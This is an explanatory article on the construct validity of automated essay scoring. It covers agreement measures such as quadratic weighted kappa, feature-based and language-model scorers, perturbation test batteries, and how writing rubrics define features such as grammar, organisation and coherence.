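# Construct validity of automated essay scoring: which writing features a scorer should track

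## What automated essay scoring is and what construct validity asks of it

Automated essay scoring is the use of computer programs to mark student writing. Testing companies and school systems use it because human marking is slow and expensive, especially when two people must read every essay. According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020), such programs had scored the work of about fifteen million test takers in three years. Researchers usually judge a program by how closely its scores match those that human raters give the same essays. Whether a close match is enough depends on what people take the scores to mean, which is the subject of construct validity, an idea from psychological testing.

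### How developers build a scoring program

Most scoring programs start from essays that people have already scored. A developer fits a statistical model to some of these essays to predict the human score from the text, then checks its predictions on the rest. For example, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, used 17,307 argumentative essays, each with a score from 1 to 6. They trained their models on 13,845 essays, used 1,731 to pick the best version of each model, and kept the last 1,731 for the final test. They used agreement with the human scores both to pick the best versions and to evaluate them in the final test.

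The information that scoring models take from the text has changed over sixty years. Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page described in 1966, used surface counts such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. A linear regression combined these into a weighted sum, with the weights set to fit human scores as closely as possible. From the late 1990s, commercial systems such as e-rater, built by the Educational Testing Service, used a wider range of hand-designed features covering grammar, vocabulary and text structure. Neural networks later made hand-designed features unnecessary because they learn their own representation of an essay from its words. Many now build on a language model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of general text. The newest systems, LLM scorers, use a large language model to produce the score, often without any training on scored essays. In this approach,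 which researchers call zero-shot scoring, the user gives the model the marking instructions and the essay and asks for a score.

Each generation of automated scorers made it harder to tell what a score is based on. Anyone can read the weights in a regression like Page's, but the smaller version of BERT has 110 million adjustable numbers, and developers haven't labelled any of them with the writing feature it measures, such as organisation.

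### Where the human scores come from

Raters work from a rubric, a written description of what an essay must show to earn each score, and they usually practise on benchmark essays, which already have an agreed score. They may give one holistic score for the whole essay or separate trait scores for qualities such as grammar. In high-stakes examinations, two raters have traditionally scored each essay, and a more experienced third rater has settled any difference of more than one point. A program trained on these scores learns to predict the results of this procedure, including its compromises.

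Much of the research rests on one set of these scores. The Hewlett Foundation sponsored a public competition in 2012, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), and the essays from it became the field's standard dataset. American high school students wrote them in answer to eight prompts, as the field calls writing tasks, and two raters scored each one. Kabra and colleagues give these figures:

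| Prompt | Type of task | Essays | Average words | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | 1,783 | 420 | 2–12 |
| 2 | Argument | 1,800 | 430 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 1,726 | 127 | 0–3 |
| 4 | Reading comprehension | 1,772 | 109 | 0–3 |
| 5 | Reading comprehension | 1,805 | 147 | 0–4 |
| 6 | Reading comprehension | 1,800 | 180 | 0–4 |
| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 205 | 0–30 |
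| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 710 | 0–60 |

One point is a third of the scale on prompt 3 but a sixtieth on prompt 8, so raw errors cannot be compared across prompts. On five prompts, the typical answer is closer to a long paragraph than to an essay. Critics of the competition pointed out that on four prompts the raters graded only content, not writing ability, and that on four the official score was the higher of the two when the raters disagreed. "Essay scoring" on ASAP therefore covers more than one kind of judgment. A later collection, ASAP 2.0, is more uniform. It contains argumentative essays based on source texts, written by students in grades 6 to 10 and all scored on a single holistic scale from 1 to 6. The 17,307 essays in the example above come from ASAP 2.0.

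### Measuring agreement

The simplest measures are exact agreement, the share of essays to which program and rater give the same score, and adjacent agreement, the share on which they differ by at most one point. Both are easy to inflate on a short scale. Researchers therefore prefer quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements most heavily. Li, Kurimchak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI*, reviewed 107 studies of automated scoring and found QWK in 41.8 per cent of them, more than any other agreement measure. The formula is

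$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{observed}}}{P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{observed}}$ is the total penalty for disagreements between the rater and the program across all the essays. $P_{\text{chance}}$ is the total expected by chance, given how often the rater and the program each use each score. If the rater gives an essay score $r$ and the program gives it score $p$, on a scale with $K$ points, the penalty for that essay is $\left(\frac{r-p}{K-1}\right)^2$. On a three-point scale, the penalty is 0 if the scores match, 0.25 if they differ by one point and 1 if they differ by two.

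In an example with ten essays, the rater gives three a 1, four a 2 and three a 3. The table shows the program's scores for the same essays, with the count expected by chance in brackets (for the top left cell, 3 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.6).

| | Program: 1 | Program: 2 | Program: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: 1 | 2 (0.6) | 1 (1.5) | 0 (0.9) | 3 |
| Rater: 2 | 0 (0.8) | 3 (2.0) | 1 (1.2) | 4 |
| Rater: 3 | 0 (0.6) | 1 (1.5) | 2 (0.9) | 3 |
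| Total | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The scores match on seven essays and differ by one point on three, so the observed penalty is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. By chance, they would differ by one point on 5.0 essays and by two points on 1.5, for a penalty of 1.25 + 1.5 = 2.75. QWK is 1 − 0.75/2.75, or about 0.73.

QWK depends on the size of the disagreements as well as their number. If the program had given a 1 instead of a 2 to the essay the rater scored 3, exact agreement would stay at seven in ten, but QWK would drop to 0.50. A program that gave every essay a 2 would have perfect adjacent agreement and a QWK of zero. QWK also depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose the rater had given eight of the ten essays a 2, one a 1 and one a 3, and the program had agreed except that it scored two of the rater's 2s as a 1 and a 3, and the rater's 1 as a 2. There would again be seven matches and three one-point misses,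 but QWK would be 0.40.

A QWK above 0.70 is generally considered acceptable for operational use and one above 0.80 strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), which takes the convention from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. These cut-offs call for some caution because QWK varies with the distribution of scores and the definition of the scale, and its fixed quadratic penalty need not correspond to anything in the rubric (*Beyond Holistic Scores*, 2026). Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, recommend variants of another agreement coefficient, Gwet's AC2, as more reliable across conditions. A better coefficient would fix some of these problems, but any coefficient of this type is calculated from two sets of scores, without using the essays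 themselves.

### What validity adds

A construct is the ability a test is meant to measure. In essay scoring, it is a defined form of writing ability, such as arguing a position from sources. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick described two ways a score can fail to measure its construct accurately, and held that both occur in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a score leaves out part of what the test is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues, for example, used baseline models that processed only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each essay. Nearly 2,700 essays in the collection are longer than 512 words, so their endings could not affect their scores. If the construct includes bringing an argument to a conclusion, the scores for these essays don't measure that skill, however closely they match the raters' scores.

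Construct-irrelevant variance, the opposite fault, is variation in scores caused by something the test is not meant to measure. For example, a program might give a higher score to a student who has memorised an all-purpose opening paragraph full of phrases common in high-scoring essays. Messick called this irrelevant easiness. A test can also have irrelevant difficulty, as when a source text is so hard to read that capable writers do badly on the essay about it.

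Which differences are irrelevant is often disputed, as Messick conceded. Spelling belongs to the construct in a test of written English, but arguably not in a history examination. Measurement specialists therefore now apply the word "valid" to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to a test or, by extension, a scoring program. The same program's scores might be good enough to tell a student that a second draft improves on the first, but not to justify refusing someone a university place. This is also the official view of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, set out in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which they publish jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, and a committee is revising it.

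Under this approach, a developer states the claims an interpretation depends on and looks for evidence for each. Someone who reads a program's score as a measure of argumentative writing assumes that the raters' scores reflect that ability, that the program's scores match the raters', and that the match holds for new essays and new groups of students. QWK provides direct evidence about the second claim. A developer with strong evidence for that claim must still support the others, and Messick explicitly said that a simple correlation between test scores and some criterion was not enough on its own to establish validity.

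### How closely language models match human raters

The evidence that LLM scorers match human raters is mixed. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded QWK for 38 of them, and the values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with many below 0.70. They gave no overall average because the studies used different measures and some published only their best result. One study alone reported values from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the dataset. Li and colleagues had the impression that agreement tended to be higher on public datasets such as ASAP than on ordinary classroom essays, but they did not test this. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

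Newer models sometimes do better. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the official rubric and 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, with no scored examples. The best reached a QWK of 0.604, close to the roughly 0.6 that the best model reached on the same dataset in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026). Two human raters agree with each other at 0.745. The proprietary model Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.59 to 0.85, so it may agree with the raters as well as they agree with each other, or considerably less well. Smaller models trained on the dataset's human scores reach 0.78 to 0.80. A model fitted to thousands of scores can beat the human–human figure by averaging out the quirks of individual raters,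 without judging writing any better than they do.

The open-weight models also shared a fault that a single coefficient does not show. They gave 97 per cent of essays a score of 2, 3 or 4, while the raters gave 85 per cent of essays those scores. Essays that the raters scored 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models.

Outside the public datasets, the results are worse. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best QWK from any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. Giving the models the university's full rubric brought none of them closer to the human marks, and it made Gemini's marks clearly less accurate. That would be odd if the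 marks depended on the rubric's criteria. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026), published in *Assessing Writing* in April, similarly found that the human raters were consistent with one another and so were the AI systems, but that agreement between the two groups was only moderate.

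One explanation is that the machines' marks depend on different features. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 mostly linguistic features of each assignment and found that the human marks correlated reliably with 5 of them and the machine marks with 20. The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because their mark was an average of three models and averaging strengthens such correlations. The pattern also did not hold at Nottingham. Even so, two markers can arrive at the same mark from different evidence. In the ten-essay example, any procedure that produced the same ten numbers would have a QWK of 0.73. On ASAP 2.0, a formula that used only word count, with cut-offs set from 100 scored essays, reached 0.688, higher than any of the open-weight models Rangel and Davalos tested.

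When human judges score by set criteria, the 2014 standards advise developers to check that the judges apply those criteria and are not swayed by something irrelevant, such as handwriting. A program that replaces the judges needs the same check, and Kabra and colleagues argue on this ground for testing scorers feature by feature. QWK cannot provide this check because it doesn't show whether the score depends on the quality of the argument or on something that has merely tended to accompany good arguments in the essays people have scored so far. In the second case, the agreement could fail as soon as students learn what the program counts.

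## Three positions on whether a scorer must track named features

If a scoring program's only job is to copy human raters, it doesn't matter which features of writing it uses. A technical report on the CRASE5 scoring engine from the American testing company ACT (2026) fits this view, defining automated scoring as an algorithm that can "emulate hand scoring behavior". Researchers who expect more disagree about what to require. Some want developers to build scorers out of features that writing teachers would recognise. Others will accept any scorer, however opaque, that passes a separate test on each feature. Some developers of classroom software argue that a scorer can earn trust without any explicit account of the construct. Part of the disagreement comes from words like "track", "reflect" and "capture", which can refer to three different relationships between a score and a feature of writing.

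### Correlating, responding and representing

If the feature is grammar, scores correlate with it when essays with fewer grammatical errors tend to get higher scores. A scorer responds to grammar if adding errors to an essay, and changing nothing else, lowers the essay's score. A scorer represents grammar if a researcher can work out from the scorer's internal numbers how grammatical an essay is.

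Correlation is the easiest of these to get, because the qualities of good writing tend to go together. If students who write more also make fewer errors per sentence, the scores from a formula that uses only word count will correlate with grammar. But adding twenty errors to an essay without changing its length would not change its score. A scorer can also respond to a feature that doesn't correlate with its scores. For example, a scorer might give the lowest mark to any essay copied from the source text. If nobody in the sample copied, copying can't correlate with the scores, even though the scorer would penalize it.

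A language model may also represent information that has no effect on its score. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) found an apparent case in *Inside the Scorer*, a study of 25 small open-weight models scoring 75 responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English. To find a rubric criterion inside a model, they compared its internal activity on strong responses with its activity on copies that another model had made worse on that criterion. The difference gave a direction, and they pushed the model's activity along it to see whether the score moved. Relevance of the argument had one of the most distinct directions of the six criteria, yet pushing along it had no detectable effect on the score. Pushing along the other five directions did move the score, but not selectively. For an essay with damaged grammar, for example, a push towards better vocabulary worked almost as well as a push towards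 better grammar.

These models were not trained to follow instructions, and each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of essays, so scorers in use may behave differently. Still, the result shows that finding a criterion inside a model does not establish that the criterion controls the score.

### Building the features in

In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) thought we should care how a computer scores essays even if its scores are comparable to human scores. They criticized what they called the brute-empirical approach, and their clearest example was the first version of e-rater. It computed about 60 features, and a statistical procedure kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted the human scores on each prompt. The definition of good writing could therefore change from one prompt to the next, so a student who wrote the same way on two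 prompts might get different scores, even though the raters used one rubric for both.

Ben-Simon and Bennett argued for scoring essays on a fixed set of features chosen because they belong to good writing. In their view, to read a score as a measure of writing ability, people need to know which qualities of writing went into it and how much each one counted. A fixed set gives them an account that makes sense to a writing teacher, which a procedure that keeps whatever predicts best does not. They also expected that such a scorer could describe how groups of students differ in their writing, and that teachers, parents and policy makers would find its results more credible.

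The Educational Testing Service had already moved in this direction. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, described a new version with a small set of features that stayed the same on every prompt. One scoring model could serve a whole assessment, and its weights could come entirely from expert judgement. Attali and Burstein distrusted agreement because a scorer that uses only essay length can do almost as well on it as human raters, and, as they put it, "such a system is not valid". Ben-Simon and Bennett list twelve features for the new version, in five groups:

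| Aspect of writing | What e-rater V.2 computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | Four error rates, one for each, relative to the number of words |
| Organisation and development | Number of discourse units (thesis, main ideas, supporting ideas, conclusion) and their average length |
| Topical vocabulary | Similarity to top-scoring essays, and the score category whose essays use the most similar words |
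| Word complexity | Word repetition, rarity of the vocabulary, average word length |
| Essay length | Total number of words |

The labels on the left describe broader qualities than the calculations on the right measure. Page, of Project Essay Grade, called the intrinsic qualities of writing "trins" and the approximations that a computer can count "proxes". For organisation, Attali and Burstein compared each essay with a five-paragraph template: an introduction, three body paragraphs that each make and support a point, and a conclusion. An essay loses credit for missing parts and gains none for a fourth main point. This is a reasonable prox for the essays that American schools teach, but it would undervalue a well-organised essay with a different structure.

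The grammar measure has a less obvious problem, which is that it still partly depends on essay length. To detect errors, the program looks for pairs of adjacent words or parts of speech that are much rarer in edited text than expected. Many essays contain no errors of a given kind, so Attali and Burstein added one to every count before dividing by the number of words, and then took the logarithm to get a distribution that was easier to work with. A 200-word essay with no errors therefore has a rate of 1/200, the same as a 400-word essay with one error (2/400), while a 400-word essay with no errors has half that rate. Attali and Burstein, who had tried to keep the influence of length out of the feature, noted this effect themselves.

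A scorer of this kind responds to its features because they are terms in its formula. Adding an error that the program can detect lowers the score by a calculable amount. But the validity argument depends on the scorer responding to the trin, and the formula only guarantees a response to the prox. Someone writing for the machine can raise the prox without improving the trin. Kabra and colleagues recall a 2014 demonstration in which Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, used a program to generate meaningless essays full of obscure words. E-rater consistently gave them a 5 or 6 out of 6.

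Once the features are chosen, someone must still decide how much each should count. Ben-Simon and Bennett asked two committees of writing experts to set the weights, using essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American students' attainment. The committees at first proposed very similar weights, but their judgements diverged after one committee was shown the weights that best predicted human scores. The scorer based on that committee's weights mostly behaved like scorers with statistically derived weights, while the other committee's scorer differed from them in many consistent ways. Ben-Simon and Bennett concluded that experts might start from the statistical weights and adjust them only somewhat. That may well be sensible, but the weights would then depend largely on the raters' scores, although the method was meant to let experts decide them.

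### Language models inside a feature-based design

A language model could be a much better proxy for something like coherence than a count of discourse units, but it is also much harder to inspect. Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai describe a compromise in a 2026 report, *Scoring Writing & Speaking on the Duolingo English Test*, about an online exam that universities use for admissions. According to Huang and colleagues, they object that direct scoring with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Duolingo instead divides the construct into parts, called subconstructs, and confines each language-model feature to one of them, so that the feature can affect the final score only through that part.

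The test's technical manual from Duolingo (2025) lists four subconstructs for writing and gives an example feature for each:

- **Content:** how close the response is to the prompt when a model turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
- **Discourse coherence:** a rating from 0 to 6 from a language model that has learned from experts' ratings.
- **Lexis:** the share of words at level C1 or above, the advanced levels of the European framework for language ability.
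- **Grammar:** the average depth of the sentences' parse trees, which is greater when phrases and clauses are nested inside one another.

This design limits the damage that an opaque component can do. If coherence counted for a quarter of the score, a bad coherence model could distort only that quarter. But the design can't ensure that the coherence rating measures coherence. Experts may give higher coherence ratings to essays with richer vocabulary. A model that learned this pattern would do the same, and vocabulary would count twice, once as vocabulary and once as coherence.

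The same question arises for scorers that use a language model at every stage. In *AutoSCORE* (2025), one LLM agent extracts the parts of an answer that the rubric mentions, and a second agent assigns the score from this structured record. A reader can check the record against the essay, which is an improvement over seeing only a score, but testing is still needed to determine how the second agent weighs the entries.

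Duolingo's manual offers a different kind of support. The automated writing scores correlate with human ratings at 0.85, and human ratings correlate with one another at 0.87. Duolingo infers from the similarity that its scorer attends to the same subconstructs as the raters and gives them the same weights. This doesn't follow. Suppose raters give equal weight to grammar and vocabulary, the two vary equally, and they correlate at 0.8 across test takers. A machine that measured grammar perfectly and had no information about vocabulary would still correlate with the raters' scores at

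$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.8}{2}} \approx 0.95$$

The argument infers what the scorer responds to from what its scores correlate with, and the word-count formula shows that this is unsafe. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) is more cautious about the process. It tells teachers that the AI does not judge writing as a human rater does, and that the features act as "clues" to ability. It also states, less cautiously, that the AI agreed with humans about 85 per cent of the time. If that figure is the manual's 0.85, it is a correlation, not the share of scores that matched.

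### Testing any model from outside

Kabra and colleagues don't require a scorer to have any particular design. They want every scorer, whether it uses hand-designed features or a neural network, to face the same set of tests, which can treat it as a black box. Their argument for such a feature battery has roughly these steps:

1. Human scoring of essays depends on many features, including factuality, grammar, organisation, coherence and lexical sophistication.
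2. A scorer must therefore respond to each of these features if its scores are to measure writing ability.
3. QWK can't show whether a scorer responds to any given feature.
4. If a scorer does respond to a feature, its score will fall when someone damages that feature in an essay.
5. Researchers should therefore damage each feature in turn, check what happens to the score, and report the results alongside QWK.

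The battery that they propose has fifteen tests, which add text to an essay, delete text from it, modify it or replace it with computer-generated nonsense. Several of them correspond fairly closely to a named feature:

| Feature | What the tester does to the essay |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Inserts statements that are plainly false |
| Relevance | Inserts encyclopedia sentences on another subject, or song lyrics |
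| Development | Deletes the opening or closing sentences |
| Organisation | Deletes sentences at random |
| Coherence | Shuffles the sentences |
| Grammar | Introduces errors in word order, articles and verb agreement |
| Lexical sophistication | Swaps a word in each sentence for an ill-fitting synonym |

The claim about QWK is sound, and Kabra and colleagues add that QWK does not distinguish a scorer that overreacts to small changes from an overstable one, which reacts too little. Step 4 needs careful alterations to reduce two problems. Deleting sentences also shortens the essay, and an ill-fitting synonym may be rarer than the original word, so a scorer that raised its mark after the swap might be responding to lexical sophistication and missing the misuse.

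The move from step 1 to step 2 is harder to defend. Kabra and colleagues support step 1 with earlier research, including work that treats scoring as category learning, in which a rater combines many features to sort essays into classes. This research describes what raters do, which does not settle what a scorer should do. Raters may give higher marks for neat handwriting, but a scorer should not copy that. Raters may also miss things a scorer should track. A rater with a few minutes for each essay can't check many facts, but if the test is supposed to measure accurate use of evidence, a scorer should respond to false statements even when the raters missed them.

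Whether a feature belongs in the score also depends on the task. Kabra and colleagues ran their tests on all eight ASAP prompts, including the four that raters graded only for content. On those four, a scorer that gives the same mark to an essay and to a copy with broken grammar may be scoring as it should, but the same result on an English-language examination would be a serious fault.

A feature can belong in the score without changing it every time. On a scale from 0 to 3, a rater can notice three ungrammatical sentences in an answer, think slightly less of it and still give it a 2. If an automated scorer also gives it a 2, the matching scores are not evidence of overstability. A tester can partly avoid this problem by comparing the scorer's unrounded predictions, where available, or by damaging the essay more.

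Kabra and colleagues asked 200 people to score altered essays, and report that the altered version always got a lower score than the original. So, at least under these conditions, people not only use these features but lower their scores when someone damages them. The conditions made lower scores more likely, though, because the raters knew the original's score when they marked the altered version. An examiner sees only one version of an essay, and might not notice that its conclusion is missing a sentence or that two of its examples have changed places.

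Step 2 would be more defensible if it started from the construct. A scorer should respond to a change in a feature if the test is meant to measure that feature, the change is large enough that a competent rater applying the rubric would lower the score, and nothing else in the essay has changed to offset the damage. This makes the battery more modest, since the list of features now depends on the test and someone has to justify each entry. It also makes a failure more informative, because the scorer's developer can't reply that the feature was never part of the score.

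Passing is weaker evidence, because a scorer might lower its mark for a shuffled essay just because pronouns now appear before the names they refer to, without any wider sensitivity to how the argument develops. Most of the fifteen also test for overstability, so they can expose construct underrepresentation but are less able to expose construct-irrelevant variance. To detect such variance, a tester would need to change something that shouldn't affect the score and check whether the score changes.

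The outside approach requires a scorer to respond to features, not just correlate with them. The scorer doesn't have to represent those features internally, so one that responded correctly to every relevant change would pass even if no researcher could find grammar or coherence anywhere inside it. This is the main attraction of the approach for language models, but the approach applies equally to scorers with built-in features. Kabra and colleagues tested five scorers, including the feature-based EASE, and found that none was robust.

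### Doing without an explicit construct

Both of these approaches grew out of examinations, where a score can decide a university place. In classrooms, by contrast, RAND's *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* reports that students rarely receive substantive feedback on their writing about texts, and that assessing this writing is a burden for teachers. Software that comments on a draft within seconds could be useful there even if its scores were too rough for an examination.

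West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield defend this kind of use in *Trustworthy Automated Essay Scoring without Explicit Construct Validity* (2018). They note that people have usually defended automated scoring with hand-crafted features and psychometric research. They argue that this defence is a poor fit for modern machine learning, which has no hand-crafted features, and for formative classroom use, where the purpose is to help students improve. They therefore propose a separate framework for evaluating classroom scorers and apply it to Revision Assistant, from the software company Turnitin.

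This position relies on the rubric, the product's behaviour and the results in schools rather than on a theory of which features make up writing ability. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin 'Revises' the Writing Process* (2017), Turnitin collected about 500 pieces of student writing for each prompt, scored them on a 16-point rubric and used a machine-learning model to score new drafts. Students saw the results as signal-strength icons for qualities such as analysis, focus, organisation and evidence. In a study of a pilot of the product, Turnitin also describes sentence-level comments and automatic checks for drafts that are off topic, are not genuine attempts or quote too heavily from the source.

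The named features remain, because a student still sees an icon labelled "organisation" and will take it to be about organisation, even though the developers didn't have to specify how to compute it. The construct is now defined by the rubric and how the raters use it, instead of by the features. If the raters' scores for organisation mostly followed their general impression of the essay, the icon would also reflect that impression.

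The evidence from schools has a different weakness. Mayfield and Butler's *Districtwide Implementations Outperform Isolated Use of Automated Feedback in High School Writing* studied 33 Californian high schools that used Revision Assistant in 2016–17, and reports moderate evidence of growth in student outcomes. This may be more useful than any coefficient of agreement to a school deciding whether to buy the product. But students who use such a program also write and revise more, and they might improve for that reason even if some of the signals were wrong. As the title indicates, results also depended on whether a whole district adopted the product or teachers used it in isolation, which has nothing to do with how the model scores an essay. Growth in outcomes is therefore much stronger evidence that using the product helps than that its organisation signal measures organisation.

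The appeal to classroom use also makes the position harder to hold. An examination scorer marks each essay once, but in a classroom students revise their drafts after reading the feedback and resubmit them, so every revision is a small altered-essay test. A student who repairs the structure and sees no change in the organisation signal learns that the repair was pointless, and one who raises the signal by pasting in a few more sentences learns to pad. A classroom scorer can be less accurate than an examination scorer, and it doesn't need a representation of organisation that anyone can find. But it must respond to the changes its feedback calls for, and correlation across finished essays doesn't guarantee that it will.

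Explicit constructs can suit classrooms. eRevise started with one construct, the use of evidence from a text in an argument. According to *Supporting Students' Text-Based Evidence Use Via Formative Automated Writing and Revision Assessment*, its scores and feedback rest on features that its designers aligned with the rubrics human scorers use. The later version, eRevise+RF, adds a second construct, whether a student's revisions follow the feedback. Liu, Litman and colleagues deployed it with 6 teachers and 406 students in three schools in Pennsylvania and Louisiana, and report in *eRevise+RF* that it assessed revisions effectively. The system covers much less of writing than Revision Assistant set out to, which probably makes the explicit construct practical. A company that wants one product to score many kinds of essay has a stronger case for training it on rubric scores alone, but it then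 has to test what the product's signals respond to.

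## What rubrics say a good essay must show

Whether a scorer should respond to a feature depends on what the test is meant to measure, and the rubric is usually the best public evidence of that. Test makers also publish task descriptions, which explain what students must do and under what conditions. These documents differ a good deal, even among tests that all report a writing score.

### How the rubrics differ

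The SAT, an American college admissions test, once gave students 25 minutes to write an essay arguing for a position. *A hierarchical classification approach to automated essay scoring* (McNamara, Crossley and colleagues, 2015) reprints the essay's rubric, which describes one holistic score from 1 to 6. For the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) published two rubrics in 2022, one for an opinion essay and one for a summary of a lecture and a reading passage.

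ELLIPSE is a collection of about 6,500 timed essays by English learners in American schools. In *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues describe basing its rubric on 18 articles and 38 existing rubrics, then revising it with advice from ten teachers and a panel of researchers. The last two columns below cover the BESTEP essay task and LanguageCert Academic, an English test. The BESTEP criteria come from Huang and colleagues, and Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) describe LanguageCert Academic in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*.

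"Named" means the description of a holistic score mentions the feature. "Own score" means raters score the feature separately. A dash means no criterion mentions it.

| Feature | SAT essay | TOEFL opinion essay | TOEFL summary | ELLIPSE | BESTEP essay | LanguageCert Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Named | Named | Named | Own score | Own score | Own score |
| Organisation | Named | Named | Named | Part of cohesion | – | Shares a score with coherence |
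| Coherence or cohesion | Named | Named | Named | Own score | Own score | Shares a score with organisation |
| Vocabulary | Named | Named | – | Own score | Own score | Own score |
| Relevance | Zero if off the assignment | Named | Named | – | Own score | Own score |
| Development and argument | Named | Named | – | – | – | – |
| Accuracy of content | – | – | Named | – | – | – |

Neither BESTEP nor LanguageCert has a criterion called "development", but BESTEP's "argument relevance" and LanguageCert's "task fulfilment" may well cover some of it. The GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, would have the same entries as the TOEFL opinion essay, judging by ETS's *Analytical Writing Measure Scoring*.

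Only grammar and some form of coherence or cohesion appear in every column. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) similarly compared the top-score descriptions for ELLIPSE and four large English tests (IELTS, TOEFL, TOEIC and PTE Academic) and found three shared criteria: conventions and accuracy, language complexity, and organisation and development. These are a reasonable core for a set of features, but a shared list omits anything that even one rubric lacks. It leaves out relevance because ELLIPSE has no trait for it, although the IELTS, TOEFL and PTE descriptions all require the writer to address the task. The list does include development, even though the ELLIPSE rubric covers how well writers connect their ideas and not whether they support them.

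The gaps in ELLIPSE make sense because it is meant to measure proficiency in English. A scorer trained on its scores doesn't need to detect weak arguments, but it would be a poor choice for marking the SAT essay.

The rubrics also combine features differently. LanguageCert raters give each of the four criteria 0 to 8 points and add them up, so grammar and vocabulary make up half the total and a strength can offset a weakness. An essay with 2 for grammar and 8 for everything else gets 26 out of 32. Under the SAT rubric, an essay with "one or more" of the listed weaknesses can get a 3, so an essay with an excellent argument could get only 3 out of 6 because of its sentence structure alone. A scorer that adds up weighted features can reproduce LanguageCert's rule exactly, but not the SAT's.

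Even within one test, the construct can change from task to task. BESTEP raters score spelling and punctuation only on the short answers and cohesion only on the two longer tasks. ETS's *Writing Scoring Guide* (2025) covers two newer TOEFL tasks, an email and a post in an online class discussion. The discussion task, which ETS (2026) kept when it revised the test in January, has criteria for relevance, elaboration, sentence variety, word choice and errors, but none for organisation. A scorer could therefore give almost no weight to the order of points in a discussion post and still measure what ETS wants, as long as the post is clear.

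### Defining and measuring the features

Suppose a prompt asks whether a town should run more buses, and a student writes: *Our town should run more buses. Many students live too far away to walk to school.* Small changes to these two sentences show what each feature involves.

Grammar is the easiest trait to damage. These two sentences contain one error each: *Our town should runs more buses. Many students lives too far away to walk to school.* A common measure is error density, the number of errors divided by the number of words. Here it is 2/16, or 0.125. Wang and colleagues count errors with the checking program LanguageTool, so their figure misses any error the program can't detect.

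A developer must also check which errors a test counts as grammar. The *English Proficiency Scoring Rubric for English Language Learners* (the ELLIPSE rubric) divides such errors among three traits. Grammar covers the forms of words, as in "students lives", syntax covers how the writer builds sentences, and conventions cover spelling, capital letters and punctuation.

Some errors shouldn't lower an essay's score. According to ETS's *Overview of the Analytical Writing Measure*, an occasional spelling or grammatical error does not affect a GRE score, while serious and persistent errors lower it. The 2025 TOEFL guide allows even top-scoring responses a few slips of the kind a competent writer makes under time pressure, such as "there" for "their". If a tester adds one such slip and the score stays the same, the scorer has followed the rubric.

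Organisation is the arrangement of an essay's parts. A student might write, *For these reasons, our town should run more buses. Many students live too far away to walk to school.* Both sentences are grammatical, but the first refers to reasons the student has not given yet. To measure organisation, a person or program can label what each sentence does (state a position, give a reason, conclude) and compare the sequence with one that suits the task. Choosing that sequence is difficult, as with e-rater's five-paragraph template, because a good essay can open with its conclusion.

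Cohesion consists of visible links in the wording, such as repeated words, pronouns and connecting phrases like "for example". Coherence is whether the ideas make sense together. A text can be cohesive without being coherent: *Our town should run more buses. Buses have wheels, and people invented the wheel thousands of years ago.* One simple measure of cohesion is the proportion of neighbouring sentence pairs that have a content word in common. This pair scores 1 because "buses" appears in both sentences. The student's original pair scores 0, even though its second sentence gives a reason for the first.

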